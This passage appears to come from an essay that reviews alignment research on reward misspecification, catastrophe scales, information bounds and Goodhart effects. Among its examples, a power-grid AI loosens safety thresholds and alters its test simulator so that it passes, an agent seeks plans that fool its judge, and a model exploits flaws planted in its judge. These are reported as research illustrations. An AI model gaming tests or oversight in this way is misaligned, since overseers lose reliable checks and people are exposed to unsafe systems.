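The harm from a return to baseline depends on the candidates. A machine that acts at random can do little damage, but a very capable system might put the whole world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, turn this distinction into a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is the expected true value if no one deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is the expected true value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, an outcome is η-catastrophic if

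expected V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

With η = 0.5, the AI has destroyed at least half the difference between the two. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than the baseline but destroys almost none of that difference.

The paper illustrates the scale with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose people have spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks. Replacing the city with a random arrangement of blocks would be a catastrophe, because the result would contain no buildings or parks. But it would almost certainly be better than the worst possible city, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst case. Marklund and colleagues think this value is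 the right standard because the usual worry about AI is that it will pursue some other goal and destroy what people value as a side effect, not that it will try to do the opposite of what they want.

In a simpler example, where a point moves around a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An AI that left them with 3.9 would cause a 0.5-catastrophe, even though 3.9 is positive.

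### An argument that harm is typical

The strongest case that extreme divergence is likely comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). In its model, a designer gives an agent a reward function, U, that approximates the true one, V. Both functions are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about. The designer fixes U before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected U. An approval estimate fits this model if it scores plans only by their results. The model doesn't cover a judge that also objects to a plan's methods, for example because the plan deceives people.

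The paper contrasts a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. The second robot's competence makes it dangerous, because it will do everything it can to bring about whatever the function favors, which may look nothing like the world we know. In another example, an AI maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could rule out this trick, but there may be too many others to list.

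The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information U must contain about V. It assumes that the true value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that knowing what the agent can attain reveals nothing about which outcomes are good. For the agent's expected V to reach a threshold t, U must then carry at least

(1/a) · D(t, q) bits,

where

D(t, q) = t · log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

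Here q is the uninformed value: the expected V from maximizing the best reward function someone could write with no information about human values or the environment, plus half the standard deviation of that V. The other input, a, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins.

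Unlike the result about spikes, this theorem covers every way of building U, including hand-written rules and learned reward models. If U carries too little information, expected V falls below the threshold. Because this is an average, a particular designer could still get V above the threshold by luck.

### Why the designer needs so many bits

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and 1% of outcomes are safe. The outcomes fall at random into a billion groups. In any given environment, the agent can attain only the outcomes in one group, and the designer doesn't know which.

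The agent will choose whichever attainable outcome U ranks highest, so U in effect contains a list of a billion choices, one for each group. For an even chance of safety, half of these choices must be safe. If the designer knew nothing about V, only about 1% would be safe. The probability that a random list of n choices is at least half safe is roughly 2^(−2.33n). A message of K bits lets the designer pick the best of 2^K random lists, so finding one that is half safe takes about 2.33 bits per choice. This is D(0.5, 0.01), since q in this simple case is the share of safe outcomes. A billion groups therefore require 2.33 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

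With much less information, optimization does little better than chance. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest training set used by Aouad and colleagues contain at most 300,000 bits. If U contained no other information about V, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 1% to at most about 1.2%.

The threshold of 0.5 also has a natural meaning on the catastrophe scale. In this model, every outcome chosen without information about human values has the same expected V, so the orthogonal value is 0.01. If the baseline value of the world without the AI is 0.99, falling below 0.5 means losing more than half the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values. The earlier paper measures catastrophe against what an agent achieves by pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues later called that kind of definition problematic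 because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious, but the two papers agree in this simple case.

### Is 0.3 gigabytes a lot?

Language models learn from far more than 0.3 gigabytes of text. Much of that text has little to do with what people value, and a judge may fail to learn or apply the parts that do. Still, with these inputs, the bound does not rule out a safe objective. The bound is only a minimum, so an objective that meets it could still be unsafe.

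The result depends on how small the two inputs are. The table shows the information needed for a threshold of 0.5.

| Attainability | Uninformed value 0.01 | Uninformed value 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Attainability affects the requirement much more than the uninformed value does. Making the uninformed value 10,000 times smaller raises the requirement less than fourfold, while the same reduction in attainability raises it 10,000-fold.

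The top row may be surprising. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the minimum would be a few bits, because the designer would need to identify only one safe outcome. The task is difficult in this model because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so must provide a huge number of alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for a coding agent. In their example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent observes. Each record might take terabytes to write down, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. At a threshold of 0.5, each entry would need a terabyte only if the uninformed value were about 2^(−16,000,000,000,000).

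Numbers that small are not absurd, since the share of random Minecraft worlds that contain a decent city must also be tiny. But nearly all the other worlds are bad because they are rubble, so a single short rule could exclude them all. The theorem doesn't allow such a rule, because it assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

### Does knowledge about one outcome carry over to others?

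Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that relaxes the assumption. They divide the outcomes into known groups, called cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true value, but the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

They argue that this may hardly reduce the requirement. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of them. That condition seems plausible for nearly identical outcomes but not for broad cells. For example, people could go on living much as they do now in many different histories, and an agent that can't bring about one of these can usually bring about another. If a capable agent could reach this cell in half of all environments, the minimum would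 fall from 2.33 billion bits to at most 4.7 bits. One such cell is enough, because the formula uses the most attainable cell.

The task may still be hard even with such a low minimum, because the designer must describe the cell in a way that leaves no loopholes. The power-grid example shows how a description such as "few outages" can fail. The theorem makes the designer's task easier by assuming that the cells are already known, but harder by assuming that knowledge about one cell is useless for judging the next.

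The independence assumption also oddly implies that human values contain an unlimited amount of information if there are infinitely many outcomes or cells, since each has its own independent value. Suppose instead that human values depend on 10,000 known features of an outcome, each with a weight that takes 20 bits to write down. Then 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, would determine the value of every outcome, however low its attainability.

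An approximate version of those weights might still lead to disaster. Yudkowsky has claimed that small changes to even an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value an AI produced. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's examples, such as the endlessly repeated experience mentioned earlier, are rather specific small changes. They show that some small errors would be disastrous, but again not that most would be.

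Learned judges regularly agree with people about new answers and new moral arguments, which is evidence that the values of different outcomes are not fully independent. If knowing the value of some outcomes revealed nothing about others, no judge could beat chance on an outcome it had never seen. This agreement shows that knowledge of values carries over between ordinary cases, but not how far it carries over to the options that extreme optimization would find.

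The theorem also leaves out the evidence about human values that the present world contains. In the simple case, Marklund and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen policy is much more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. If 90% of policies are safe, the agent's environment already reflects what people want, but the agent doesn't use this evidence because the designer fixed U in advance. According to the later paper, the present world is so informative about human values because people have spent a long time improving it, will continue to improve it, and evolved to want things it already contains, such as oxygen. An agent that treated the state of the world as evidence about V could learn a great deal that the designer never wrote down. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want by observing the world, asking questions and receiving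 feedback.

### How much optimization is safe?

The same paper includes a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law. The agent starts with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or human values, and a KL penalty limits how far optimization can move it from them. If some of these starting policies are in fact better than others, then however few bits of information about V the designer can provide, some choice of U and penalty strength raises expected V above its starting value.

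The proof uses a reward U = cV + noise, where V is true value, c is a small positive number, and the noise is normal and independent of V. As the designer begins to relax the penalty, expected V rises at a rate of c times the average variance of V among the starting policies, so a little optimization helps even if U is nearly all noise.

This is an existence result too. It applies to a specially constructed reward whose errors don't tend to favor bad options, and it leaves open how strong the penalty should be and how large the gain is. The theorem about harm, by contrast, applies to every reward that carries too little information.

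The simple case also shows why limited search is safer. Suppose 90% of policies are safe and U is pure noise. An agent that considers ten ordinary policies and picks the one with the highest U still has a 90% chance of a safe outcome, while an agent that considers every attainable outcome has a 1% chance.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also call for a limit on optimization. They argue that some error is inevitable because objectives never fully capture what developers want, and training never satisfies an objective exactly, since models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimization is imperfect. Citing the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, they argue that for general-purpose AI the "plausible default" is that continued optimization eventually becomes harmful. Avoiding this would require the errors to have a thinner tail than the true values,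 which they consider unlikely because errors can grow in any of the many respects that training leaves unconstrained. Since developers can't tell in advance when optimization will become harmful, they recommend stopping it early or restricting the size of models.

The argument is weakest where it moves from inevitable error to probable harm. The normal judge in the earlier examples also makes errors, but it still does very well when choosing the best of a million options. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they cite cover only particular families of distributions. They also say that no one can know the tail of the errors. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The limit they recommend could still be worthwhile even if harm is only possible, provided that the breaking point is unknown and the damage would be irreversible.

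Comparing tails may not be the best way to estimate the danger. Kwa and Thomas assumed independent errors because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, but in the discussion of their work, one of them called extremal Goodhart more important overall. They did not model extremal Goodhart because they could find no simple assumption about how errors depend on true value, so we can learn little from their theorems about how likely it is.

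### What language models already know about values

One reason to think that extreme divergence is possible but not likely is that AI systems now know a good deal about what people want. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, discusses whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, should have become more optimistic after GPT-4, which seemed to follow instructions and respect moral constraints fairly well. He focuses on a narrower problem that they had emphasized, how to give an AI a usable way to tell valuable outcomes from others, and does not accuse them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. He expected developers to soon have a solution to this narrower problem that was about as good as human judgment.

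Some critics reply that knowing what people value is different from wanting it. Failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but they do not correct preferences that differ from ours. Barnett accepts the distinction and says his argument is about specifying values, not making an AI care about them. The distinction matters less for an approval estimate, because the developer chooses to optimize the estimate, whatever goals the model that produces it might have.

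Another reply is that "pretty good" judgment falls well short of what a safe outcome requires. Barnett answers that if human-level moral judgment is not enough, it is unclear where the danger would come from. One possible source is the search itself, since Demski and Garrabrant argued that no one could trust human judgment of heavily optimized proposals. GPT-4's good behavior is evidence about ordinary options, so it supports Barnett's claim but does not settle what happens with extreme ones.

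Errors may also shrink as models improve. If the judge's score for every reachable option is within ε of the true value, the top-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But training mostly reduces the average error on ordinary cases, and Aouad and colleagues found that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Optimizers also improve. If a new judge makes gross errors a tenth as often, but a faster system lets developers search a hundred times as many options, the search will include ten times as many gross errors. Better models therefore make extreme divergence less likely only if judges improve fast enough to keep up with the optimizers that use them.

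### Must an agent look for the highest score?

The theorem about harm assumes an agent that finds the outcome U ranks highest. Some alignment researchers argue that capable agents don't have to work this way. For example, developers might train two agents to make diamonds. One wants a high rating from a judge that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. The other wants diamonds. It may rate a few plans before choosing one, but it has a reason to avoid plans that fool its own ratings, because they would produce fewer diamonds. On this view, arguments that a slightly wrong judge leads to disaster apply to the first agent but not to the second.

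Critics answer that considering only a few plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because a highly capable agent's plans already result from strong selection, and safety depends on what that selection favored. They also think giving an agent the right wants is as hard as building a good judge. If a developer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones during training, the agent may come to want pictures, and it will then pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued real diamonds. A judge could be good enough without being perfect if it saw the reasoning behind each plan and improved as the agent did.

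Researchers who favor agents with their own values reply that those values can be imperfect without being disastrous. An agent that sometimes overlooks a chance to make more diamonds still makes diamonds. The critics agree, but they worry about a different kind of error, in which the agent's goal resembles the intended one only in the situations that training covered. The disagreement therefore returns to how the errors behave outside ordinary cases.

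The argument is more useful for designing agents than for defending an approval estimate as a training target. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select for high scores regardless of the model's goals. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a small model learned through ordinary training to exploit most of the flaws that researchers had planted in its judge.

### Where the two sides disagree

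The most important disagreement is about how well knowledge of human values carries over from familiar outcomes to strange ones. If each strange outcome raises new questions that familiar cases don't help answer, a judge may need an enormous amount of information, and learning to judge ordinary cases well provides little of it. If instead the same limited set of considerations applies everywhere, a judge can learn those considerations from ordinary cases, although it may still weigh them wrongly.

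People also disagree about whether a designer could describe, without loopholes, a broad and acceptable kind of outcome that a capable AI could nearly always reach. One candidate is "People go on living much as they do now." Those who expect disaster doubt that anyone can write such a description well enough that a determined search would find no loopholes.

The arguments for extreme divergence also depend on the objective staying fixed while the search grows more powerful, and on the search covering nearly everything the agent could do. An agent that keeps learning what people want, or that chooses among a few ordinary plans, doesn't meet both conditions. But developers may be tempted to widen the search, because an agent restricted to ordinary plans misses whatever a wider search could find.

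Extreme divergence is likely if the optimizer can reach many options with large estimation errors and little true value. It is possible but unlikely if such options are so rare or hard to construct that the optimizer seldom reaches them, or if developers usually find and correct the errors first.
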